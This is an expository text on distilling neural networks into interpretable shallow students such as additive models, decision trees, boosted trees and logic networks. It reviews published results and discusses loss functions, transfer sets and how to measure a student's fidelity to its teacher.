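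In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained additive students to match the scores or logits of networks with two hidden layers of 512 units. They built the curves from either small trees or splines (smoothly joined polynomials), with similar results. The table compares the tree-based students with their teachers on the true labels. Lower is better for the two error measures.

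| Dataset | Features | Measure | Teacher | Additive student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 12 | error | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Loan risk | 22 | error | 1.91 | 2.35 |
| Telescope signals | 10 | AUC | 94.06 | 90.75 |
| Pneumonia | 46 | AUC | 82.18 | 82.24 |
| Credit | 24 | AUC | 79.37 | 79.42 |

On the pneumonia and credit data, the additive student predicts as well as the teacher network. On bicycle rentals it does far worse, and its typical difference from the teacher, 0.92, is more than twice the teacher's own error. This is because the effect of the time of day depends on whether it is a working day. On working days, people rent bicycles mostly from 7 to 9 a.m. and from 5 to 7 p.m., but at weekends demand peaks between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. An additive student has only one curve for the time of day, so it has to average the two patterns.

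Adding terms $h_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for pairs of features cut the student's error on bicycle rentals from 0.98 to 0.60. Each such term is a surface instead of a curve, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 66 for 12 features to 1,035 for 46. That is too many surfaces for a person to read, though a few dozen curves are still readable.

Tan and colleagues also checked that the curves follow the teacher. They trained one teacher on pneumonia records that gave blood oxygen and breathing rate as ranges chosen by doctors instead of exact values. The student received the exact values, but its curves still had steps at the boundaries of the ranges, so the steps can only have come from the teacher.

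In another case, the credit network's score was supposed to fall as the number of months since a customer last opened an account increased, but the student's curve rose. The researchers then varied this feature in every record and ran the network again. The score rose in 70% of records, so the curve was correct for most records but misleading for the rest.

Interactions can also disappear from the curves entirely. Tan and colleagues added a term $x_1x_2$ to an artificial function, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, and trained a new teacher on it. The student's curve for $x_2$ did not change. They regard a curve as a feature's average effect, and they expected accurate networks to have the same curves however they used the features internally. Even a correct curve therefore doesn't show how the network computes its output.

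### Single decision trees

A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and gives one constant output in each:

$$f(x) = \sum_{\ell} c_\ell\, \mathbf{1}[x \in R_\ell]$$

$R_\ell$ is the set of inputs that reach leaf $\ell$, and $c_\ell$ is the output there. A person can understand one decision by following one path and reading a handful of tests, each comparing a feature with a threshold, but has to read every path to understand the whole tree. Liu, Wang and Matwin stopped at a depth of 10 in *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) because they thought people could hardly understand anything deeper. Even that limit is high for someone reading the whole tree, because a full tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves.

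Their two teachers classified handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and predicted the outcome of the board game Connect-4 from a position. Each leaf of a student stored one logit per class. These are the percentages of correct answers, with the better of two label-trained trees as the baseline:

| Depth | Digits: student | Digits: baseline | Connect-4: student | Connect-4: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
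| 6 | 71.19 | 68.49 | 69.43 | 68.35 |
| 8 | 81.25 | 80.07 | 70.70 | 67.50 |
| 10 | 86.55 | 84.50 | 73.42 | 70.44 |
| Teacher | 99.25 | | 86.62 | |

The students beat the baseline at every depth but copy their teachers poorly. The first player wins in 65.83% of the Connect-4 positions, so always predicting a win comes within four percentage points of the depth-6 student's accuracy. Liu and colleagues reported the students' accuracy but not how often they agree with their teachers. The accuracies do give a minimum rate of disagreement. If the digit network is right on 99.25% of images and the deepest student on 86.55%, they must disagree on at least 12.7%.

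Using pixels as features makes the problem worse, because each test checks a single pixel while a digit's shape is spread over many. With hand-crafted features, such as the number of closed loops or the slant of the strokes, the model would probably need far fewer tests and would be more informative to the reader.

Most software also grows trees greedily, choosing at each step the test that reduces the error most. In the product example, testing $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone doesn't reduce the error, so a greedy method may pick an irrelevant feature instead and miss the exact tree of depth two. Methods that search for the best tree as a whole avoid this problem, and according to Vidal and Ferry, several studies found that they raise accuracy on new data by a few percentage points. For products of many features, even the best tree needs exponentially many leaves. Vidal and Ferry suggest decision diagrams,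 in which branches can merge again, as a more compact alternative.

### Soft decision trees

A soft decision tree tests a weighted sum of all the features at each node and takes both branches with some probability. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, the probability of going right at node $i$ is

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and a larger $\beta$ makes the choice sharper. Each leaf has a fixed set of class probabilities. Averaging all the leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching them, gave slightly better accuracy, but an explanation would then involve every node in the tree. Frosst and Hinton therefore used only the most probable leaf, so that one path explains each answer.

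The weights at a node have the same layout as the image, so a person can view them as a picture. One node in a digit tree separated 3s from 8s based on whether there was ink in the two places where a 3 is open and an 8 is closed. In a Connect-4 tree, the first node separated games played at the edges of the board from games played in the centre.

With eight levels, the digit tree classified 94.45% of images correctly when trained on labels and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the labels and the network's predictions. The network reached 99.21%. Liu and colleagues' ordinary student of the same depth reached 81.25%. The two studies differ in details, but the comparison suggests that the kind of student mattered much more than the teacher, with weighted tests adding more than ten points and distillation about two.

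The drawback is that a path takes much longer to read. Eight nodes with 784 weights each have 6,272 weights in total, which is manageable only because they can be viewed as eight pictures. With the fifteen ECG features, a path of the same length has 120 weights, but they don't form pictures. A soft tree on hand-crafted features probably stops being readable after two or three levels.

Frosst and Hinton's third dataset comes closest to using hand-crafted features, because it describes capital letters by simple numerical attributes. On this dataset, distillation raised a nine-level tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, but the teacher, an ensemble of networks, reached 95.9%. The tree must therefore have disagreed with its teacher on at least 14.9% of the letters.

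### Boosted trees

In a boosted model, each new tree corrects the error that the earlier ones left:

$$F_M(x) = \text{const} + \nu \sum_{m=1}^{M} \gamma_m h_m(x)$$

Here $h_m$ is a tree, $\gamma_m$ is its weight, and the small number $\nu$ keeps any single tree from dominating. If every tree has only one test, the sum is an additive model. Deeper trees let features interact. In their study of children with respiratory failure, Che and colleagues used up to 100 trees with three levels, so up to three features could interact in each tree.

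A boosted-tree student can have 700 tests, which is too many to read, so people read a summary instead, usually a ranking of features by importance. Liu and colleagues objected to boosted trees as students because the student must then itself be explained.

Che and colleagues used three kinds of teacher: a standard feedforward network, an autoencoder (a network first trained to restore corrupted inputs), and an LSTM, which reads the measurements day by day. They made training targets in two ways. The direct method used the network's predicted probabilities. The indirect method trained a logistic regression to predict the true outcome from the activations of the network's last hidden layer, then used the regression's probabilities. Trees trained with the indirect method copy the regression, so they explain the network's own output less directly.

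One task was to predict which of the 398 children would die within 60 days, and 80 did. The table shows the AUC for each target model and for the boosted trees trained to mimic it.

| Network | Network itself | Trees copying it | Regression on its activations | Trees copying the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.7288 | 0.7574 | 0.7300 | 0.7673 |
| Autoencoder | 0.7313 | 0.7382 | 0.7459 | 0.7793 |
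| LSTM | 0.7726 | 0.7668 | 0.7658 | 0.7555 |

Boosted trees trained on the labels scored 0.7233, lower than every student. But with so few patients, the scores varied a lot between test runs, with standard deviations between 0.059 and 0.084. These are larger than any gap between scores in the table, so the order of the models is uncertain. In the second task, on ventilator-free days, the best student scored 0.7862 and the trees trained on the labels 0.7630, but the trees that copied the LSTM directly scored only 0.7357. Che and colleagues reported how well the students predicted outcomes but not how closely they matched their teachers.

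They also tried single trees as students, which scored between 0.668 and 0.714 on mortality. They let these trees grow until every leaf was pure, which encourages a tree to memorise noise, so these scores are weak evidence against a small, readable tree.

#### What the boosted trees ranked highest

Average airway pressure on the first day was among the top four features for five of the six student models that predicted mortality. But it also ranked at the top for the trees trained directly on the labels, so we can learn little about the networks in particular from its rank.

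The change in the PF ratio on the first day was among the top four features for five of the six students, but not for the label-trained trees. This ratio divides the oxygen pressure in the blood by the share of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. The label-trained trees ranked the two parts of the ratio, measured on later days, second and third, so both kinds of model may be using much the same information about oxygen. The difference in rankings therefore doesn't show that the networks discovered the ratio's importance. A tree can only approximate a ratio with many separate tests, so listing the ratio as a feature changes what the tree appears to rely on.

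The rankings also cover only a small part of each student's total feature importance. In the software Che and colleagues used, the importances of all features add up to 1. The top four features of the best mortality student totaled 0.135, so the other 105 inputs accounted for more than 86% of the importance.

The LSTM received only the daily measurements, while the trees trained to copy it also received fixed facts such as the admission diagnosis. If such a tree gives weight to a fixed fact, that fact can only be a proxy for something in the daily measurements.

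### Logic networks

*Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* uses a newer kind of student, a differentiable logic network. Its first layer turns each measurement into yes-or-no statements by comparing it with thresholds. The next layers combine these statements two at a time with logic gates such as AND and OR. The last layer counts how many of the gates assigned to each class are on, and the network predicts the class with the highest count. Training sets the thresholds, gates and connections. A single gate that is on when its two inputs agree would solve the product example.

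Suh and Jha compared logic networks trained with and without a teacher on 20 public tabular datasets. On 17 of them, at least one of four distillation methods beat the undistilled network, by up to 15.55 percentage points. Choosing the best of four results for each dataset makes distillation look better than it is. Their main variant improved accuracy on ten datasets and lowered it on eight.

Some of these students are small enough to trace by hand. One, for hepatitis C, kept only four of the twelve features. For one patient, "disease" got eight votes and "healthy" got seven. The "disease" votes depended on one liver enzyme, ALP, being above 40.62 units per litre and two others, AST and GGT, being below certain limits. Liver disease usually raises AST and GGT, so this explanation is medically odd, though easy to read. Suh and Jha measured accuracy on the true labels, not agreement with the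 teacher, so we can't tell from their results whether the teacher follows a similar rule. But the distilled networks for the mushroom dataset needed between 563 and 1,124 operations, too many to trace by hand.

### When a network computes a tree

A network might behave exactly like a small decision tree, for example because its training data follow that rule. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) studies when an analyst can recover such a tree efficiently. Under its definition, PAC-distillation succeeds if, with high probability, the student disagrees with the teacher on at most a small fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. The analyst may look inside the teacher as well as query it. With queries alone, the problem is NP-hard, so very probably no method is fast in every case.

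The extra assumption concerns the network's internal activations, $\varphi(x)$. Each path from the root of the tree to a node corresponds to a combined condition $S$, such as "pNN50 is high and the P-wave is missing". The assumption is that a weighted sum of the activations gives the truth value of every such condition:

$$w_S \cdot \varphi(x) = \mathrm{AND}_S(x) \quad \text{for all } x, \qquad \|w_S\| \le \tau$$

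$\mathrm{AND}_S(x)$ is 1 if all parts of the condition hold and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ limits the size of the weights. The method then works as follows:

1. Check which single tests the activations represent in this way, and keep those.
2. Extend each condition by one more test, check again, and repeat down to the depth of the tree.
3. Assemble the tree that best matches the network from the conditions that passed.

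Checking every possible condition would take far too long, but Boix-Adserà proved that activations of limited size can represent only a limited number of these conditions with small weights, so the list stays short. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of input variables and the size of the tree. For other distributions, it also grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

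He tested the method on networks trained to imitate random trees with two to five levels over 100 yes-or-no inputs. The largest search recovered four of the five deepest trees perfectly, to two decimal places, and its result for the fifth was correct on 97% of inputs. It checked about 539,000 conditions, 0.02% of those possible.

These networks had learned from data that a small tree generated, which is the most favourable case. Boix-Adserà points out that networks also learn functions that no small tree can express. Even if a network computes a tree, its activations may not represent the tree's conditions in the simple form the method needs. The theorem also assumes that the tree tests the network's own inputs. The heart-rhythm network's inputs are raw voltages, so an analyst would first have to turn the fifteen ECG features into yes-or-no statements and look for those in the activations.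 The guarantee would then hold only if the network's outputs followed a small tree of exactly those statements.

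## Training the shallow model on the network's outputs

Once an analyst has a feature list and a kind of student, the training itself is short. For the heart-rhythm network it goes like this:

1. Freeze the teacher, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Assemble the transfer set, preferably from traces outside the teacher's training data.
3. Run the teacher on every trace and record its logits.
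4. Compute the fifteen hand-crafted features from the same traces.
5. Fit the student to predict the teacher's outputs from the features.
6. Test the student on traces held out of step 5, ideally from other patients, since two traces from one person are often nearly alike.

Recording logits is more flexible than recording probabilities, because probabilities can be computed from logits but not the reverse. The label-trained baseline should use the same traces as the student, so that only the targets differ. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the transfer set and deciding what counts as an error when fitting the student.

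### Matching logits or probabilities

The simplest objective is the squared difference between the student's logits and the teacher's. If $u(x_n)$ are the features of trace $n$, $g$ is the student and $z_n$ are the teacher's logits, then over $N$ traces

$$L_{\text{logit}} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert g(u(x_n)) - z_n \rVert^2$$

Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained shallow networks this way, but their students used the input $x_n$ directly instead of the features $u(x_n)$. They explained their preference for logits with the example of a teacher that outputs logits (10, 20, 30). The corresponding probabilities are about 0.000000002, 0.000045 and 0.99995, so a student trained on the probabilities can almost ignore the first two classes, while a student trained on the logits has to match all three values.

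Different logits can also give identical probabilities. The triple (−10, 0, 10) is the first triple with 20 subtracted from every entry. In the softmax, this multiplies every exponential by $e^{-20}$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_i-20}}{\sum_j e^{z_j-20}} = \frac{e^{-20}\,e^{z_i}}{e^{-20}\sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Ba and Caruana count this as another advantage of logits, because the logits show a difference in how the teacher processes the two cases that the probabilities don't. For explaining the teacher's decisions, it is more of a drawback. The shift of 20 doesn't affect the teacher's probabilities, and ordinary training doesn't control it. If the heart-rhythm network's logits all shift upward together on noisy traces, the student needs a noise feature to predict them, and noise looks important although it never changes a diagnosis. Subtracting each trace's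 mean logit from its logits avoids this, and turns both triples into (−10, 0, 10).

Training on logits may also make a small tree use its few tests to separate nearly certain cases from even more certain ones. In a two-class problem, the gap between the logits grows by 4.6 when the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and by the same amount when it rises from 0.9999 to 0.999999. Squared error treats these two steps as equally large.

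Hinton and colleagues match probabilities instead, but soften them first by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}, \qquad L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_i p_i(T)\,\log q_i(T)$$

Here $q_i(T)$ are the student's probabilities at the same temperature. At $T = 10$, the logits (10, 20, 30) give probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the less likely classes now affect training. After training, the student's temperature returns to 1.

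The two objectives are closely related. If $s_i$ are the student's logits and there are $K$ classes, the gradient of the softened loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{soft}}}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{T}\big(q_i(T) - p_i(T)\big) \approx \frac{1}{KT^2}\,(s_i - z_i)$$

The approximation holds when $T$ is large compared with the logits and both sets of logits average zero for each example. At high temperature, matching softened probabilities therefore amounts to matching logits with the mean removed. At lower temperatures, training the student puts less weight on matching the logits of classes to which the teacher assigns very low probability. Those logits may be mostly noise, because the teacher's training hardly constrains them, but they may also contain useful information.

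The best temperature seems to depend on the student's size. On handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues found that any temperature above 8 worked about equally well for students with at least 300 units in each of two layers. With 30 units per layer, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 were clearly better. Ba and Caruana used very large students and got their best results by training them on logits. A tree on fifteen features is tiny by comparison, so moderate temperatures are worth trying.

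### Leaving out the true labels

When true labels are available, people usually mix them in:

$$L = \alpha\, T^2 L_{\text{soft}} + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{label}}$$

$L_{\text{label}}$ is the cross-entropy with the true labels at a temperature of 1. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the gradients of the softened loss, which shrink as $1/T^2$. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the relative weight of the teacher's outputs and the true labels.

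The labels make a compressed model more accurate, but they make it a worse explanation of the teacher. Suppose again that the teacher associates recorder hum with atrial fibrillation. It gives atrial fibrillation a probability of 0.9 on normal traces with hum and 0.1 on normal traces without it. At a temperature of 1, a student that minimises the mixed loss on a group of similar traces outputs $\alpha$ times the teacher's probability plus $1-\alpha$ times the share of true cases, which is zero for normal traces. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the student outputs 0.45 and 0.05. The apparent effect of hum falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the student classifies the traces with hum correctly, so the labels hide part of the error the analyst was looking for.

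A student meant to explain should therefore normally learn from the teacher's outputs alone, as Ba and Caruana's students did.

### Shallow networks on speech and images

Ba and Caruana wanted to know whether deep networks need their depth. The task on TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech, was to recognise phones, the individual sounds of speech. Teacher and student both received hand-crafted features instead of the raw waveform. The researchers cut the sound into overlapping 25-millisecond windows and computed the energy in 40 frequency bands spaced to suit human hearing, plus the total energy. They added how fast these values were changing and how fast that rate was changing. Each input combined the features from one window and its seven neighbours on each side. This made 1,845 numbers, too many for anyone to read the student's weights on all of them.

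The teacher was an ensemble of nine convolutional networks, which apply the same small learned filters at many positions in the input. Each student had a single nonlinear hidden layer.

| Network | Training targets | Phone error |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow, 8,000 units | true labels | 23.1% |
| Shallow, 8,000 units | teacher's logits | 21.6% |
| Shallow, 400,000 units | true labels | 23.6% |
| Shallow, 400,000 units | teacher's logits | 20.0% |
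| Deep, three hidden layers | true labels | 21.9% |
| Single convolutional network | true labels | 19.5% |
| Teacher ensemble | true labels | 18.5% |

The students and the shallow networks trained on labels used the same 1.1 million examples, so the improvement came from the targets. Ba and Caruana suggest that the teacher filters out mislabelled examples and replaces hard yes-or-no targets with smoother ones. If so, a student can beat a label-trained network because its targets are easier to learn, so beating it is weak evidence that the student has captured how the teacher works. The larger student also had about 180 million parameters, which makes it hard to interpret even though it is shallow.

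The image experiment used CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes. The researchers normalised each image's contrast and then whitened the pixels, which removes the correlations between them. In early trials, networks without convolution did badly at any depth, so the researchers gave the students one convolutional layer and one pooling layer (which summarises neighbouring values) as a feature extractor. A student trained on the outputs of a four-network ensemble had an error of 14.2%, compared with 11.0% for the ensemble and 21.8% for a network of the same design trained on labels. The student was also trained on a million extra unlabelled images, which may explain some of its advantage over the network trained on labels.

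Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, repeated the image experiment with a stronger teacher, an ensemble of 16 networks. They also searched automatically for good training settings, so that a poor student could not be blamed on careless tuning. These are the best accuracies for students with up to 31.6 million parameters:

| Student | Correct |
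|---|---|
| No convolution, one hidden layer | 70.2% |
| No convolution, two hidden layers | 74.3% |
| One convolutional layer | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 90.3% |
| Three convolutional layers | 92.3% |
| Four convolutional layers | 92.6% |
| Teacher ensemble | 93.8% |

Distillation cannot make up for a student's inability to compute the right things from its input. The best student without convolution must disagree with its teacher on at least 19.5% of images. Adding ordinary layers didn't help, since students with four or five hidden layers did worse than those with two.

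This result applies to students trained on pixels. A hand-crafted feature such as pNN50 already finds the same shape wherever it occurs in a trace, roughly as convolution does in an image. The speech students, which started from designed features, came much closer to their teacher. Convolution also matters less for speech, as Urban and colleagues note, so the two experiments don't isolate the effect of the features. But they do suggest that a shallow student depends heavily on features designed in advance.

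### Choosing the transfer set

The teacher's training data are the most convenient transfer set but often a poor one. A network that has partly memorised its training examples gives higher probabilities to its predictions on them than on new examples. These outputs resemble the true labels, so a student trained on them becomes more like the baseline trained on labels. Ba and Caruana had no other speech data and had to reuse the training set, which they say widened the gap between student and teacher. But Hinton and colleagues found that the original training set worked well, perhaps because their digit network was strongly regularised, meaning that its training discouraged memorisation.

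The problem is most severe with tabular foundation models, large networks that take a labelled table as part of their input and predict the labels of further rows without retraining. If the row to be predicted is already in the table, the input includes its label. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical five-class case in which the teacher spreads its probability over two or three classes for rows outside the table, but gives more than 99.9% to the true class for rows inside it. The soft targets for rows inside the table are therefore effectively plain labels.

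Their remedy is to use out-of-fold predictions. They divide the data $D$ into five parts, or folds, with similar class proportions. For each fold $D_k$, the teacher receives the other four as its table and predicts only the rows in $D_k$:

$$\tilde p_i = f(x_i \mid D \setminus D_k) \quad \text{for } x_i \in D_k$$

After five rounds, every row has a soft target from a teacher that was not trained on that row's label. Across 153 datasets, boosted trees trained mainly on these targets had an average AUC of 0.882, compared with 0.908 for the teacher and 0.872 for the same kind of trees trained on labels.

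Tanna and colleagues call out-of-fold targets mandatory and say that students trained without them do worse than students trained on plain labels. But every run in their ablation table used out-of-fold targets, so the table doesn't test this claim. In the same table, which covers neural-network students on five datasets, training on the true labels alone gave an AUC of 0.863, compared with 0.829 for the full method. The argument for out-of-fold targets is still convincing when the teacher has the labels in its input. For an ordinary network, the strength of the argument depends on how much the network has memorised.

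Out-of-fold targets also have a drawback when the aim is to explain one particular network. An ordinary network's weights depend on all its training data, so the analyst must retrain it five times to get these targets. The student then learns from the five retrained networks instead of the hospital's own. If one of them relies more on P-waves and another more on beat spacing, the student blends the two. New traces are better because the analyst can run the hospital's network on them directly.

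A transfer set can also lack a whole class. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the transfer set for a student model trained to recognize digits. The student then misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its baseline score for "3" was too low. After they raised that score, it misclassified only 14. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the soft targets for other digits. However, the researchers chose the correction using the test set, and the student was a neural network that received every pixel. A tree on fifteen features would probably recover much less about a rhythm missing from its transfer set.

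The fitting software can fail even with a good transfer set. In a companion study of 19 medical datasets, *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) trained LightGBM boosted trees to copy a teacher with an AUC of 0.985 on a three-class kidney dataset. The student reached only 0.749. The researchers blame their method of fitting the classes by regression, which they say fails with three or more classes. An analyst who saw only the low score might have concluded that important features were missing. Training the same trees on the true labels is a useful check, because a student that scores far below that baseline suggests a fault in the fitting.

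### Synthetic examples

If there are too few real examples, the analyst can create artificial ones. Urban and colleagues randomly mirrored, cropped and recoloured their training images, then stored the teacher's logits for each altered version. *GEAR* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a generator, a model that produces new rows resembling those in a table. It discarded the generator's labels and used the new rows only as inputs to the teacher.

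Their analysis shows why more rows help only up to a point. The part of their error bound that depends on the generated rows is

$$H(M) = B\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) + \frac{2C}{\sqrt{M}}$$

where $M$ is the number of generated rows and $B$ and $C$ are constants. $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ measures how far the generated rows' distribution $Q$ is from the real one, $P$. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. More rows shrink the second term but leave the first as it is. In the experiments, going from as many generated rows as real ones to ten times as many raised a neural-network student's AUC by 0.98 points on two-class tasks, where a point is 0.01. Going from ten to forty times added only 0.29.

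Trees trained only on generated rows sometimes did worse than trees trained on labels. With TabPFN, one of the three teachers, they scored about 2.6 points lower on two-class tasks. After further training on real rows, they scored about 1.3 points higher than the label-trained trees. Qin and colleagues mix true labels into this second stage because they want an accurate model. An analyst who wants an explanation could keep the stage but leave out the true labels.

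The heart-rhythm network takes only traces, so the analyst can't just generate new rows of feature values, such as a high pNN50 with normal P-waves. The analyst has to generate or alter a trace and then compute the features from it. If the trace doesn't resemble a real recording, the network still gives an output, but that output may have little to do with how it behaves on patients' recordings. A shallow model trained on many such traces can match the network closely on them and assign importance to features that hardly matter on real recordings.

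### Decisions made in sequence

When a network plays a game or steers a machine, each decision affects which inputs come next. If the shallow model is trained only on states the network reached, its training data lacks the situations that its own mistakes lead to. One small error can lead to a state unlike any in that data, where the model makes larger errors.

VIPER, a method from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deals with this by collecting states from the student's play as well:

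1. Let the teacher play, and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Train a decision tree on the collected states.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the teacher would have done in each state the tree reaches.
4. Add these states to the collection, train a new tree, and repeat.
5. Keep the tree that performs best.

Before training each tree, VIPER draws states from the collection with a probability proportional to

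$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the teacher's estimate of the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the value if the teacher chooses the action. The weight is large where a wrong action would greatly reduce the future reward, such as when a ball is about to pass the paddle, and close to zero where all actions lead to about the same reward.

On the Atari game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won all 21 points, as its teacher did. DAgger, an earlier method that also collects the states the student visits but doesn't weight them, needed 7,967 nodes for the same score.

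The Pong tree was trained on hand-crafted features extracted from the game's images, while its teacher, a deep Q-network, received the images themselves. Bastani and colleagues call the tree's input seven-dimensional but list eight quantities: the ball's position and velocity in two directions, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. They also trained another network on the seven-dimensional input, but only to compare how long it takes to check the robustness of a network and of a tree. The list leaves out the opponent's paddle, so the tree cannot show whether the teacher responds to it.

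A tree can get a perfect score and still play differently from the teacher. In a simplified version of Pong, where teacher and tree received the same five numbers as input, a 31-node tree got the maximum score in trials. A formal check then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree's paddle wobbled and could miss the ball. The teacher did not fail from that position. Bastani and colleagues wanted a controller they could prove safe, and for that purpose they could repair the tree by adding a node. To explain the teacher, an analyst would also have to compare the two models' moves state by state, and separate the states the teacher reaches in its own play from those reached only through the tree's mistakes.

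## Measuring how closely the student matches the teacher

After training the student, the analyst runs it and the teacher on the same held-out traces and compares their outputs. No single metric captures every difference between them. The two models might give the same diagnosis with different confidence, or rank the traces in the same order but use different thresholds to separate sick from healthy.

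### What each measure leaves out

Top-class agreement is the share of traces for which both models give the highest probability to the same class. If $p_{ik}$ is the teacher's probability for class $k$ on trace $i$ and $q_{ik}$ is the student's, then

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k p_{ik} = \arg\max_k q_{ik}\big]$$

This treats a teacher probability of 0.51 exactly like one of 0.99.

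For a student trained on logits, the analyst can report the share of variance explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (z_i - s_i)^2}{\sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

Here $z_i$ is the teacher's logit for one class, $s_i$ is the student's, and $\bar z$ is the teacher's average. $R^2$ depends on how much the teacher's logits vary across the traces as well as on the student's errors. Suppose the teacher's logits have a standard deviation of 4 and the student's errors have a standard deviation of 1. Then $R^2$ is $1 - 1/16$, or about 0.94. On borderline traces alone, where the diagnosis is in doubt, the teacher's logits might have a standard deviation of only 1, and errors of the same size would give an $R^2$ of 0. A student can therefore have a high $R^2$ over all traces and still do no better on the borderline ones than always predicting the teacher's average logit for those traces.

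The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full sets of probabilities and is 0 if they are identical:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k p_{ik}\log\frac{p_{ik}}{q_{ik}}$$

It can contradict top-class agreement, as these two invented traces show:

| Teacher | Student | Same top class? | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.49, 0.51 | no | 0.0008 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.40 | yes | 0.46 |

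The divergence also has no upper limit, so a few traces on which the student gives almost no probability to the teacher's class can dominate the average. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each model's predicted probabilities with the average of the two models' predictions, and it never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69).

Rank measures, such as Kendall's τ and the average decision ordering from the jet study, test whether both models put examples in the same order, regardless of the cut-off either model uses. A student that outputs half the teacher's probability of atrial fibrillation ranks all traces in the same order as the teacher, but with a cut-off at 0.5 it never diagnoses the condition.

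One can also compare how the two models rank the classes within one example, but this works poorly when there are many classes. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2026) reports this comparison for image networks with 1,000 classes. The rank disagreement with the teacher was 99.7% both for distilled students and for networks trained without the teacher's outputs. Most of those classes have probabilities near zero, and their order is largely noise.

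### Two verdicts on the power-grid tree

How closely a student appears to match its teacher can depend on what counts as a match. The tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled from their grid controller matched the teacher's first choice in 78.3% of test states. When they counted a match within the top three actions, agreement rose to 99.9%.

The top-three figure is easy to achieve here because the teacher chooses only a few actions often. The 78.3% is also less impressive than it looks, because one leaf of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always picks the same action, a rearrangement of substation 8. If that share also holds on the test states, the other leaves contribute at most 10.4 percentage points of the agreement. A rule that always chose this action, without using any features, would therefore match the teacher at least 67.9% of the time. An analyst reading feature importance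 from the tree would be interpreting only the remaining 10.4 points or less.

Dmitruka and Freivalds also trained a random forest of 100 trees, which matched the teacher's first choice in only 63.3% of states. By the same estimate, that is worse than the constant rule. They suspect the training targets caused the low match. The targets were three random draws from the teacher's action probabilities in each state, so the same state could appear with contradictory answers. In simulated operation, however, the forest and the tree each kept the grid running to the end in 59 of 100 runs. Their fidelity differed by 15 points, so performance can't serve as a measure of fidelity.

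The researchers collected only states in which at least one power line carried more than 85% of its limit. This suits a study of emergency decisions, but the agreement figures don't apply to calm periods.

### Agreement without a teacher

Two models can agree because both are usually right. For example, on 1,000 traces from a two-class task, a 95% accurate teacher makes 50 errors and a 90% accurate baseline trained on the labels makes 100. With only two classes, they disagree only when exactly one is wrong, which can happen on at most 150 traces. They therefore agree on at least 85% of the traces, even though the baseline was trained without the teacher's outputs.

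If $a_T$ and $a_B$ are the two accuracies and the errors are independent, the expected agreement is

$$a_T a_B + (1-a_T)(1-a_B) = 0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

In practice, the models' errors usually overlap, because a noisy trace is hard for any model. If the baseline also gets 30 of the teacher's 50 misclassified traces wrong, the two models disagree on only 20 + 70 = 90 traces and agree on 91%. A student with 93% agreement would then have gained two percentage points from distillation, compared with seven if the errors were independent. The analyst therefore has to measure the baseline's agreement with the teacher and report the student's fidelity as a gain over it.

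Even this gain can mislead, because a student that becomes more accurate will usually agree more with an accurate teacher. It helps to split the traces by whether the teacher was right. The table compares three classifiers: the baseline, whose errors are independent of the teacher's; a student that closes half of the baseline's gap to the teacher on both groups of traces; and one that is always correct.

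| Model | All traces | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label-trained baseline | 86% | 90% | 10% |
| Student | 93% | 95% | 55% |
| Perfect classifier | 95% | 100% | 0% |

The perfect classifier has the highest overall agreement and reproduces none of the teacher's errors. An analyst who suspects that the teacher responds to recorder hum is looking for those errors, so the last column is the most informative. It is also the least precise, because a test set of 1,000 traces contains only 50 teacher errors, which gives the student's 55% a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

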